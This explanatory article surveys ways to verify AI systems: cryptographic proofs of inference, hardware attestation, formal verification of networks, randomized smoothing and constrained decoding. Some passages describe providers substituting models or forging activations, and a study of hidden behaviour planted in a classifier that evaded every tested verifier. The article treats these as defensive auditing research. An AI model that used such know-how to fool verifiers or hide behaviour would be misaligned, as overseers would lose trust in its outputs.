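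FlashProve keeps the weights secret, but *Sable* is not zero-knowledge, since each of its proofs reveals some values calculated from the weights. About 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a secret model, so Sable is suitable only for public weights or for auditors who are allowed to see them.

### What proofs cost

The table shows how quickly speeds have risen. Some of its figures come from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which warns that results for different systems are not directly comparable because hardware, security levels and input lengths vary.

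| System | Date | Model | Hardware | Proving speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM | 2024 | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | One A100 GPU | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens (2.6 tokens per second) |
| zkGPT | 2025 | GPT-2 | CPU server | 21.8 seconds per run |
| NanoZK | 2026 | One small layer, a sixth as wide as GPT-2's | One CPU | 94 seconds |
| DeepProve | 2026 | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | CPU server | 1.4 tokens per second |
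| Attestable | August 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | One H100 GPU | 53 tokens per second |
| Sable | November 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens (44 per second) |
| FlashProve | November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | One H100 GPU | About 110 tokens per second |

The start-up Attestable labels its figures as alpha results and limits the text to 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

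FlashProve's speed figure counts all the tokens the system processes, including the prompt. It comes from batches of 24 texts with 1,024 tokens each. One batch takes about 220 seconds and, under the default setting, certifies 24 new tokens. A text processed alone takes 58.8 seconds. Llama 4 Maverick is also easier to prove than its size suggests, since it uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token.

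Proving an output still takes much more computation than generating it. In *Sable*, a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and the GPU time for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of about 72 times per GPU for FlashProve, rising to about 94 times under the heaviest load. A client could reduce the cost by requesting proofs of only some answers. If it picks 1% of the answers at random after the provider has signed them all, an overhead of 50 times raises the total bill by about half.

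The overhead arises mainly because the proof has to account for every intermediate number. Running Qwen2.5-32B on 16,384 tokens produces about 600 billion numbers that the prover has to commit to, nearly 20 times the number of weights in the model. They don't fit in memory, so the prover in *Sable* goes through the model twice, one layer at a time, and recalculates numbers instead of storing them. Xia and colleagues add that AI chips are built for fast low-precision arithmetic, while provers mostly have to use the chips' slower integer units.

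The client must also download and check each proof. For 4,096 tokens, a proof in *Sable* is 134.8 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. A FlashProve proof is about 18.8 MB and takes 17 to 21 seconds to check. FlashProve also requires the client to download a 6.5 MB commitment once per model. The provider needs about 39 minutes to produce that commitment and can use it for about 16 million requests.

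NanoZK proves each layer separately. Each proof includes commitments to the layer's input and output, and the client checks that the output of one layer is the input of the next. The provider can then prove all the layers at the same time on different machines. Wang measured whole layers only up to a width of 128. For GPT-2's layers, which are 768 wide, Wang projects about 68 seconds per layer on a GPU, or 14 minutes for all 12 layers in sequence.

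An auditor short on time can check only some of NanoZK's layers. Choosing the layers where a disturbance would most affect the output covers more of the risk than choosing at random, but the auditor won't notice tampering confined to the other layers. The provider has to commit to every layer before learning which ones the auditor will check.

Proof software can contain mistakes, so FlashProve's developers used Lean to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They released two verifiers, a slow one in Lean and a fast one in C++, which agreed on every test proof. Pogorelec reports Anthropic's warning that the paper, the Lean version and the working code may not match exactly. The prover has no formal proof. A bug in it couldn't make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak the weights.

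### Letting the client do the easy part

If the weights are public, the client can avoid most of this overhead. In *Maverick*, a system from Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), the server multiplies the matrices as usual and sends back the results. The client checks them and performs the other operations itself.

Freivalds' check must be modified to save the client work when a model generates text one token at a time. For each token, the server multiplies a weight matrix M by a single vector x and returns y. To check this, the client would choose a random vector r and compare (rM)x with ry, but computing rM takes as much work as computing Mx. Merbaum and colleagues make r almost entirely zeros, so the client needs only a few rows of M. That alone would be unsafe, because a client that sampled 40 of 4,096 rows would miss a single wrong entry 99% of the time. An error-correcting code solves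 this problem by spreading every error over many positions, and anyone can apply the code to the public weights in advance.

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a protocol that lets a client use Llama 2-70B with 179 MB of local storage, while running the model locally would take 140 GB. With this protocol, a laptop without a separate graphics card generated 7 to 15 tokens per second from Llama 4, which it could not have run on its own. The server does virtually no extra work, but the client needs a fast connection. The tests used a 1-gigabit-per-second connection.

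### Committing to everything and opening a little

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, replace the full proof with a spot check:

1. The provider runs the model and commits to all of its activations.
2. The client sends a random number, which determines a path through the network. The path starts at one output and passes through one randomly chosen neuron in each layer until it reaches the input.
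3. For every neuron on the path, the provider reveals its activation, the activations that feed into it and the weights that connect them.
4. The client recalculates each neuron on the path and checks that every revealed number matches the commitments.

The commitments are Merkle trees. The provider hashes each piece of the data, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. To prove that a piece belongs to the tree, the provider reveals the piece and one neighbouring hash at each level, which comes to 30 hashes for a tree with a billion pieces.

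On Llama-2-7B, the provider needed 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the activations. The proof was about 3.4 MB, and the client checked it in 12.44 milliseconds. On the same computer, zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove a run and 2.36 seconds to check the proof, although its proofs are smaller, at 183 kB.

The speed comes from a weaker guarantee, which Anchuri and colleagues call other-model soundness. It applies to a provider that runs a different model and honestly commits to that model's activations. If the two models' outputs differ by more than a set amount, the client will probably notice. The guarantee doesn't cover a substitute whose outputs are closer than that, such as a lightly compressed version of the same model. More importantly, it doesn't cover a provider that invents the activations or the answer.

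Such a provider could falsify a single neuron. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through that neuron, so the client would need about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of catching the fraud. With a full proof, the client would catch it almost every time.

Anchuri and colleagues tried to forge activations and failed. In one test, they searched for activations that would imitate a genuine run of the chat version of Llama-2-7B, then checked about 3.5 million paths, all of which showed a clear mismatch. These results show that certain attacks fail, but they acknowledge that stronger ones may exist and leave full soundness for language models as an open problem.

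The weaker guarantee may be enough to deter a company from routinely serving a cheaper model, because every request is another chance to catch it. It is much less useful to the hospital if someone wants to change a single dose. The provider also has to reveal some weights and activations with every proof, so the method doesn't currently keep a model secret.

### Proofs of training

Researchers have applied the same techniques to training, where a proof can show that each weight update followed from the declared data and settings. This takes much more computation because the proof must also cover how the updates were calculated. Xia and colleagues report in their survey that a system called VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step of fine-tuning for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a run of 1,000 steps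 would take about one and a half to three days, even though this type of fine-tuning changes only a small add-on to the model.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well the finished model performs, without involving the training run. The auditor picks a measure, such as how accurately the model predicts text, and the developer commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after that, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The developer then runs the model on the texts and proves the resulting score. For the model's main operations, this took 41 to 59 seconds with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds with 13 billion.

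The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long the training took, but the proof gives no information about which data the developer used. A regulator who wants to know whether a model learned from stolen medical records would need the kind of proof that takes more computation. Proofs can also apply to a measure of fairness between groups that the auditor chooses, and a later section covers these proofs.

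### Attested hardware

Attestation serves the same purpose with much less computation. When a protected server starts, its processor hashes the software it loads. The client sends a fresh random number, and the processor signs the number together with the hash, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old signature. The client then compares the hash with that of the software it expects. This software must also check the hash of the weights, because otherwise the signature would identify the program that runs the model but not the model itself.

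The server runs the model as usual, and most of the extra work is encrypting data on its way in and out. Xia and colleagues describe such hardware as fast, whereas even the fastest proofs multiply the computation needed for a request many times over. Attestation can also protect the user's data. Anthropic and the company Pattern Labs have worked on a design in which only servers verified as trustworthy can read a user's prompts.

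The client has to trust the manufacturer to keep its keys secret and to have built a processor that isolates the protected software. The client also has to trust whoever examined that software, since the processor will sign the hash of a faulty program too. Anthropic's 2025 compiler bug could have occurred on an attested server whose signatures were all valid. Researchers have also broken the protection of such processors by physically tampering with the hardware, which is a serious weakness when the provider owns the machine.

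### Which assumptions the proofs rest on

Sumcheck with a live verifier requires no unproven assumptions, and even a provider with unlimited computing power could cheat only by luck. The same is true of the check in *Maverick*. A proof of inference depends on unproven assumptions about its commitments and the hashes that replace the client's challenges.

Many systems rely on the difficulty of finding discrete logarithms. Modulo 17, for instance, the discrete logarithm of 13 to the base 3 is 4, because 3^4 = 81 leaves a remainder of 13. Trying every exponent works for such small numbers but would take far too long in the groups that cryptographers use, which usually consist of points on an elliptic curve.

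A provider can commit to a number w by choosing a random number s and publishing

g^w · h^s

where g and h are fixed public elements of the group. If the provider could find the discrete logarithm x for which h = g^x, the commitment would equal g^(w + xs). It could then pick any other w and adjust s so that the sum stayed the same, which would allow it to swap the weights after committing to them. The random s would still hide the original w, so the secret would survive even though the proofs had become worthless.

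NanoZK relies on this assumption, which Wang notes would not withstand a quantum computer. FlashProve and *Sable* use only hash functions and error-correcting codes, which Xia and colleagues consider plausibly safe from quantum computers. Hash-based proofs are usually longer. NanoZK's proofs for a 12-layer model total about 83 kB, compared with 18.8 MB and 134.8 MiB for the two hash-based systems, although these prove far larger models. The security analysis of a hash-based system also idealizes the hash function by treating its outputs as truly random.

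The December 2026 joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI about weaknesses in deployed cryptography shows that cryptographic assumptions can fail in practice. The companies are withholding their methods and named no algorithms, so users of a proof system cannot tell from the statement whether their system depends on an affected one. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but both plan to switch to the newer US post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027.

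If one does, its developers can't simply adopt the new standards, which cover key exchange and digital signatures. They would have to replace the broken component with one that rests on a different assumption. Systems based on sumcheck may not have to be rebuilt from scratch because, as Xia and colleagues point out, the same prover can work with very different kinds of commitment.

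## Proving properties of a network for all inputs

The hospital can use a proof of inference to check which network produced a dose, but that network may still output overdoses. For some networks, engineers can prove a property of the network, such as that no input in a stated range leads to an output above a limit. The range usually contains too many inputs to try one by one, so the verifier has to calculate what the network does to the whole range at once.

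### One property, three methods

Most of the networks that researchers verify consist of weighted sums and ReLU units. ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with two such units might calculate

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose x₁ ranges from 1 to 2, x₂ ranges from 0 to 3, and the property to prove is y ≥ −0.25.

Interval arithmetic tracks only the smallest and largest value of each quantity. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 1 and 5, and the difference x₁ − x₂ between −2 and 2. The first ReLU therefore outputs at least 1 and the second at most 2, which gives

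y ≥ 1 − 2 = −1

This bound is correct but too low to prove the property. The first unit outputs 1 only if x₁ is 1, while the second outputs 2 only if x₁ is 2. Interval arithmetic loses the information that both units receive the same x₁.

A linear relaxation keeps that information by working with formulas. The first unit is stable, because its input is always positive and passes through unchanged. The second is unstable, because its input can have either sign. Between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its endpoints, (−2, 0) and (2, 2), so

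ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1

Substituting this into the formula for y gives

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 1 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 1

The right side is smallest when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where it equals −0.5. That is better, but still too low. At this point the line gives 1.5 for the second unit's output, which is actually 1.

The third method splits the problem according to the sign of x₁ − x₂. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit passes its input through, and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0. If x₁ < x₂, the second unit outputs 0, and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 1. Either way y ≥ 0, which proves the property. No better bound exists, since y is 0 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. If the property had been y ≥ 0.1, that point would have been a counterexample.

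Splitting the range of an input can work too. For x₂ between 0 and 1, the second unit is stable and y = 2x₂ ≥ 0. For x₂ between 1 and 3, the linear relaxation gives y ≥ 4/3.

Some tools use zonotopes, which represent each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. Here x₁ = 1.5 + 0.5a and x₂ = 1.5 + 1.5b, so x₁ − x₂ = 0.5a − 1.5b. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains that this representation handles weighted sums exactly and loses precision only at unstable ReLUs. In the example, zonotopes also give −0.5.

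The first two methods are sound but incomplete. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that such approximations can make "stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

### Why the cost grows

Larger networks require repeating the same steps many times. In bound propagation, a verifier carries linear bounds through the network layer by layer. If the final bound is too weak to prove the property, branch and bound splits the problem in two, as in the third method, and calculates new bounds for each part. It keeps splitting until it has proved the property for every part or found a counterexample.

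The most successful tool, α,β-CROWN, does this on a GPU. The α refers to adjustable slopes. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU graph, so the tool searches for the slopes that give the best final bound. The β refers to a method of using the conditions created by splitting, such as x₁ ≥ x₂, when calculating the bounds for each part.

Each split can double the number of cases. Thirty unstable units can produce about a billion combinations of signs, and 300 can produce about 2 × 10^90. Good bounds eliminate most combinations early, but no known method avoids exponential growth for every network.

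There is a strong reason to doubt that one exists. Finding a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete, so a method that was fast for every network would also be fast for thousands of other problems that have resisted quick solution. One of them is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list. A single unit can represent the clause "a or c or not b":

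ReLU(b − a − c)

With 1 for true and 0 for false, this equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The sum of the units for all the clauses is 0 only if the values satisfy every clause. A few more units can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that could always quickly determine whether the sum can reach 0 would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

Even so, a method that always gives the right answer exists for any fixed network, which is not true of arbitrary programs. Rice's theorem says that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, if an algorithm could always decide whether a program ever proposes an overdose, it could also be used to decide whether any program P finishes. We would apply it to a second program that runs P, discards its output, and then proposes an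 overdose, which happens only if P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it finishes.

A fixed network always finishes running. If it has n ReLU units, a verifier needs to check at most 2^n cases, and in each one the network is a linear function whose minimum is easy to find. Any other type of deployed network takes numbers with limited digits, so it has finitely many possible inputs. Trying them all would settle the question in principle, although even five 32-bit inputs have 2^160 combinations. Rice's theorem applies again to agents that can loop and store notes without limit. It rules out a method that works for all such agents, but not a proof about a particular one.

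### What the tools can prove

Since 2020, an annual competition called VNN-COMP has compared verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 competition ranked seven tools and took its problems from 25 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The smallest network had about 100 parameters and the largest 138 million.

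In July 2026, α,β-CROWN won again, against 12 other tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
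| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Rules about which turn to advise | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same label throughout a box around a set of paraphrases | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Label survives small changes to the image | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Label survives changes to between one pixel and the whole image | 18 | 0 | 0 |
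| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | Label survives small changes to the image | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives a change of 1/255 in every brightness value | 123 | 0 | 77 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGG16 but only about three fifths of the properties of transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Some of the VGG16 problems change only a single pixel, which leaves most units stable. The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites networks to compute the same function with more unstable units, which makes them harder to verify.

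The proportions in the table don't show how many images are safe in general. For the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks, the organizers removed images that a simple method had already proved safe. For the transformer benchmark, they also removed images for which they found a counterexample.

Splitting accounts for much of the success of the winner, α,β-CROWN. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation once, without splitting. It proved 544 properties to α,β-CROWN's 1,982, although part of the gap arose because SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

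Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. It gave no wrong answers in the main track, whereas α,β-CROWN gave one. On the sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT solved 89% of the problems, but the penalties for its 86 wrong answers left it with −3,270 points and a score of zero for the benchmark.

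A counterexample is a certificate, because anyone can run the network on it and see the violation. The competition doesn't yet require a certificate when a tool reports that a property holds, so users have to trust the tool. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal. For now, the competition includes some problems with known answers, such as 3-SAT problems turned into networks, and others with counterexamples that are hard to find.

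Developers can make verification easier by training a network for it, but such networks tend to be less accurate. One network trained to resist changes of 2/255 in brightness classified 83.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved that the correct label was stable for 66.0% of the images and ran out of time on 6.6%, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A network of the same design trained to resist changes of 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly, and the correct label was proved stable for 35.5%.

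Verifiers can also prove some properties that compare a network's outputs on two inputs. For example, a database can use a network to estimate how many records a query will return, and a broader query should never get a lower estimate. The verifier α,β-CROWN solved all 194 problems in the benchmark that includes this property, some of them for networks with tens of millions of parameters.

### Networks that control physical systems

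If a network steers a car, each of its outputs affects its next input. The verifier has to calculate the set of states the car could be in, pass that set through the network, and use equations of motion to find the next set. Any imprecision carries over into the next step, so the calculated set can grow far beyond the states the car can reach.

A second annual competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for such systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, but does not rank the tools. The networks are small. One, a cruise controller, has five layers of 20 units each. In its benchmark, a car 79 to 100 metres ahead suddenly slows down, and the controller has to keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance its own car covers in 1.4 seconds. The tool CORA took 3.2 seconds to prove that the controller keeps this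 gap throughout the next five seconds, for every starting state in the stated range.

CORA's results cover 23 versions of the 12 problems. It proved 14, refuted seven and left two open. One of the 14 proofs, about balancing a pole on a cart, covers less than 3% of the volume of starting states that the benchmark specifies, because CORA shrank the range of each of the four variables to 40%. In one of the open problems, a spacecraft docking manoeuvre, simulated runs looked stable but the calculated set of reachable states grew uncontrollably.

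The training method greatly affected verification time here too. In a task where a robot must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

The result can also depend on assumptions about people. Another benchmark concerns a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. For an aircraft descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA proved that the system works if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but found a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst one. These proofs also depend on the equations of motion, a kind of world model that a later section discusses.

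### Randomized smoothing

For large classifiers, a statistical guarantee may be enough. Randomized smoothing turns a classifier f into a classifier g, which adds random noise to an input many times and returns the label that f gives most often. The method uses only f's outputs, so it can be applied to networks of any size.

Suppose the noise in each brightness value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and f gives the most common label with probability p, where p is more than 1/2. Then g's label can't change as long as the change to the input is smaller than

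σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all values. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

A change of size d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how many copies can get a different label. In the worst case, the boundary between the labels is flat and at right angles to the shift. The probability of the original label then falls from p to

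Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

This stays above 1/2 as long as d is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p), so the original label keeps its majority.

Suppose that brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and f labels a photograph of a mole "benign" in a first small sample of noisy copies and then in all 300 copies of a fresh sample. As with the clean tests in an earlier section, p is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. The label is therefore safe against changes smaller than about 1.16. In an image with 150,528 values, an attacker could change one value completely, or all of them by about 0.003, without changing the label. A change of 0.003 is less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Doubling the safe distance with the same σ would require about 1.8 million copies, all labeled "benign".

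Raising σ also increases the distance, but f then has to recognize images through heavier noise. The guarantee applies to g, not f, so the hospital would have to run f hundreds of times for each photograph. The guarantee can also fail if the sample of noisy copies was unrepresentative. NNV, one of the tools in VNN-COMP, can use another statistical approach, conformal prediction, on networks too large for its exact methods.

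### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, and their attention layers are harder to bound than ReLUs because they multiply two quantities, q and k, that both depend on the input. If q and k can each be anything from 0 to 1, the best linear bounds on their product at q = k = 0.5 are 0 and 0.5, while the true product is 0.25. A layer contains many such products, followed by a softmax, and the imprecision builds up over the layers.

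*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tightens these bounds by giving the verifier a family of linear bounds to choose from for each product, instead of a single fixed pair. The method verified many cases that earlier methods could not, and it improved the bounds more for deeper networks.

The transformers in VNN-COMP still have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of their images correctly. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. That result may be unreliable, because ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, and this one contains almost no problems with counterexamples, so a tool would rarely lose points for wrongly reporting a proof.

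Text is harder to handle than images in one respect, because a verifier needs a continuous region of inputs and a sentence is a sequence of separate tokens. One solution is to work with the vectors that represent words inside the model. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) points out that a proof for all vectors within a certain distance covers replacing a word with any synonym within that distance. Such a proof doesn't cover attacks that add a sentence.

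The two sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP are verified in a similar way. One is meant to recognize when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The developers generate paraphrases of a question, use a language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers, treat each list as a point, and draw the smallest box that contains all the points. The verifier then proves that a small network gives every point in the box the right label. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. If the verifier finds a counterexample instead, it may be a point that corresponds to no sentence.

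Some work on larger language models proves more limited statements. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies claims about attention on a few samples in the first two layers of GPT-2 (124 million parameters). These certificates don't bound the model's final output.

Memory is an immediate obstacle to verifying a frontier language model. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that standard verifiers need the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds to fit on a single GPU, and they adapt methods from model training to spread the memory load over several. The coefficients can take up far more space than the weights. If a model represents each of 1,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers, a table relating every number in one layer to every number in the input has about 17 trillion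 entries, or 67 terabytes at 32 bits each. Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, is about five million times as large as the transformers in VNN-COMP.

Trying every prompt is also infeasible, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10^90 ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt.

The remaining problem is to find a property worth proving over all prompts, and more computing power wouldn't solve it. "The model never helps a poisoner" has no formal definition. "The model never writes a dose above the maximum" can be made precise, but it is almost certainly false, because a user can ask the model to repeat a sentence that contains such a dose. A model that refused would be less useful to a nurse who wanted to report an error.

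The hospital is more likely to get a proof if it gives the calculation to a separate network that takes only a patient's weight, age and a few laboratory values. That network could be about as small as those in ACAS Xu, and a verifier could plausibly prove that no input in the permitted range produces a dose above the limit. The hospital would still have to make sure that the right values reach the network and that its answer reaches the patient unchanged.

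### Proofs about exact arithmetic

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers. The deployed network rounds its calculations, so its results can depend on the order in which it adds numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a proof about the exact network may not hold for the deployed one.

Researchers planted hidden behaviour in a handwritten-digit classifier that depended on the number format or the order of addition. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Another scored 98.11% on a GPU when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed one at a time.

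Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on five such networks. A verifier that covered every possible deployment should have certified no images. Every verifier detected the network that depended on batch size, but none detected the behaviour that appeared only in a number format other than the one the verifier used. They also all missed a behaviour that only a few orders of addition would trigger, although no test environment used such an order.

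Rounding errors are less of a concern when the developer is honest. In the worked example, the true minimum is 0 and the property requires only that it be at least −0.25, while rounding errors with 32-bit numbers are around a millionth. That margin does not protect against a supplier who designs the network to magnify rounding errors. Researchers have also shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted behaviours cannot be found efficiently by inspecting a network.

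One partial remedy is to fix the number format and the order of every addition, and have the verifier follow them exactly. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is then sound for the deployed network. Repeatable kernels like those in an earlier section could provide this fixed environment, but the proof would apply only there. Szász and colleagues know of no sound verifier for environments where the order varies unpredictably.

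A verifier could also allow for the largest possible rounding error in each operation. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking a provider's calculations to within a tolerance, uses such bounds. These bounds can cover every order of addition in a given number format, but they loosen the final bound, so the verifier will fail to prove some properties that hold.

Szász and colleagues mention another alternative, fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number has the same number of digits after the point. It amounts to calculating with whole numbers, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result as long as nothing overflows. The integer models that providers use for proofs of inference have the same advantage. If the verifier also reproduced those models' rounding rules, the proof about the network and the proof of inference could refer to exactly the same calculation.

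VNN-COMP has run into the same difficulty when judging counterexamples. An input may violate a property according to a tool's arithmetic but narrowly satisfy it when the organizers run the network. Since 2026, they have checked every counterexample with one fixed version of a standard program. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organizers don't penalize other tools that reported a proof.

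## Checking each output or action before it takes effect

Engineers who can't verify a model can still verify a small program that checks its output. If such a program compares each proposed dose with the limit before a nurse acts on it, the hospital doesn't need to know what its model would propose for every possible patient. This runtime check deals with one output at a time, so it takes no more work for a large model than for a small one. It can't make the model useful, though, because a model that proposed only overdoses would have every proposal rejected.

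### Constrained decoding

A program can start checking while the model is still writing. Constrained decoding removes every possible next token that would break a grammar, so only permitted tokens remain. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The program works out how the text so far fits into the grammar.
2. It makes a mask, which marks each token in the vocabulary as allowed or forbidden at this point.
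3. The model calculates a probability for every token as usual.
4. The program sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero, scales up the others so that they add up to 1, and picks one.
5. It repeats these steps until it picks the token that ends the text. The mask allows that token only if the text is complete.

If p(t) is the model's probability for an allowed token t, and Z is the total probability of all allowed tokens, the new probability of t is

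p(t) / Z

Suppose the refund agent needs to refund a customer £40 and has just written the field name "amount" in a message to the payment system. The grammar requires a number next.

| Next token | Model's probability | Probability after masking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 45 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| forty | 0.15 | 0 |
| about | 0.05 | 0 |

The mask removes two answers that the payment system couldn't have read. It also raises the chance of overpaying from 30% to 37.5%, because it allows 45 as well as 40.

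The procedure guarantees valid form because the text at every step is the beginning of some string in the grammar, and the program can stop only when the text is a complete string in the grammar. The guarantee fails if a length limit cuts the text off early or the program implements the grammar incorrectly.

The implementation of constrained decoding matters a good deal. Developers usually write their constraints in JSON Schema, which describes the fields a message must have and the values each can take. Geng and colleagues tested six constrained-decoding programs on almost 10,000 schemas from real software, and the best program supported twice as many as the worst. The closed services from OpenAI and Google handled the fewest schemas but very rarely broke one they accepted. A shop can cope with a rejected schema more easily than with one that the service accepts but fails to enforce. *Stay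 Within Your Bounds* (2026) compares decoders on a smaller set of JSON tasks and reports that only its own decoder produced perfectly valid output with all three models tested.

Constrained decoding can save time. If the grammar permits only one continuation, such as the name of the next field, the program can insert it without running the model. On schemas for tool calls, a program called Guidance took 6.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 15.4 for the same model without constraints. Outlines, another such program, took 30.3 milliseconds per token, plus about 3.5 seconds to prepare each schema. The project behind Guidance also publishes the benchmark, so these figures would be more convincing if others reproduced them.

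### Whether a required format harms the answer

Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether constraints make models reason worse. Geng and colleagues found that constraints improved accuracy by up to 4%. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) found large losses in models with fewer than three billion parameters. Ray either asked for JSON in the prompt or enforced it with a mask, first on short puzzles and then on requests to add meetings to a calendar.

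| Task | JSON format | Valid outputs | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles | Requested | 61.5% | 19.7% |
| Puzzles | Enforced | 100% | 11.0% |
| Calendar | Requested | 100% | 91.5% |
| Calendar | Enforced | 100% | 48.0% |

The loss on the puzzles is smaller than it looks, because many of the correct answers in the "requested" row came in malformed JSON that other software couldn't have used. If we count only answers that were both correct and usable, the score was 12.0% without the mask and 11.0% with it. With the mask, the share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%, so a developer who checked only for formatting errors would have wrongly concluded that the outputs were much better.

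Of the 104 calendar failures with the mask, 102 had a wrong duration and no other mistake. In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the model wrote a valid request for a 180-minute one.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that the mask is not to blame for such losses. Suppose an answer Y consists of T tokens, and Z₁ to Z_T are the total probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step. Masking changes the probability of Y from P(Y) to

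P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z is at most 1, so the probability of the correct answer rises or stays the same. This assumes that the grammar permits the correct answer, and that the prompt, the required format and any reasoning before the answer are the same with and without the mask. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding under these conditions.

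If they are right, the mask alone can't have caused the calendar errors, because the model's answers were already valid without it and a mask that permitted those answers would have left them unchanged. Something else must have differed, perhaps the prompt, or a detail that the mask enforced but the validity test ignored, such as the order of the fields. This suggests checking the prompt and the schema before giving up on constraints.

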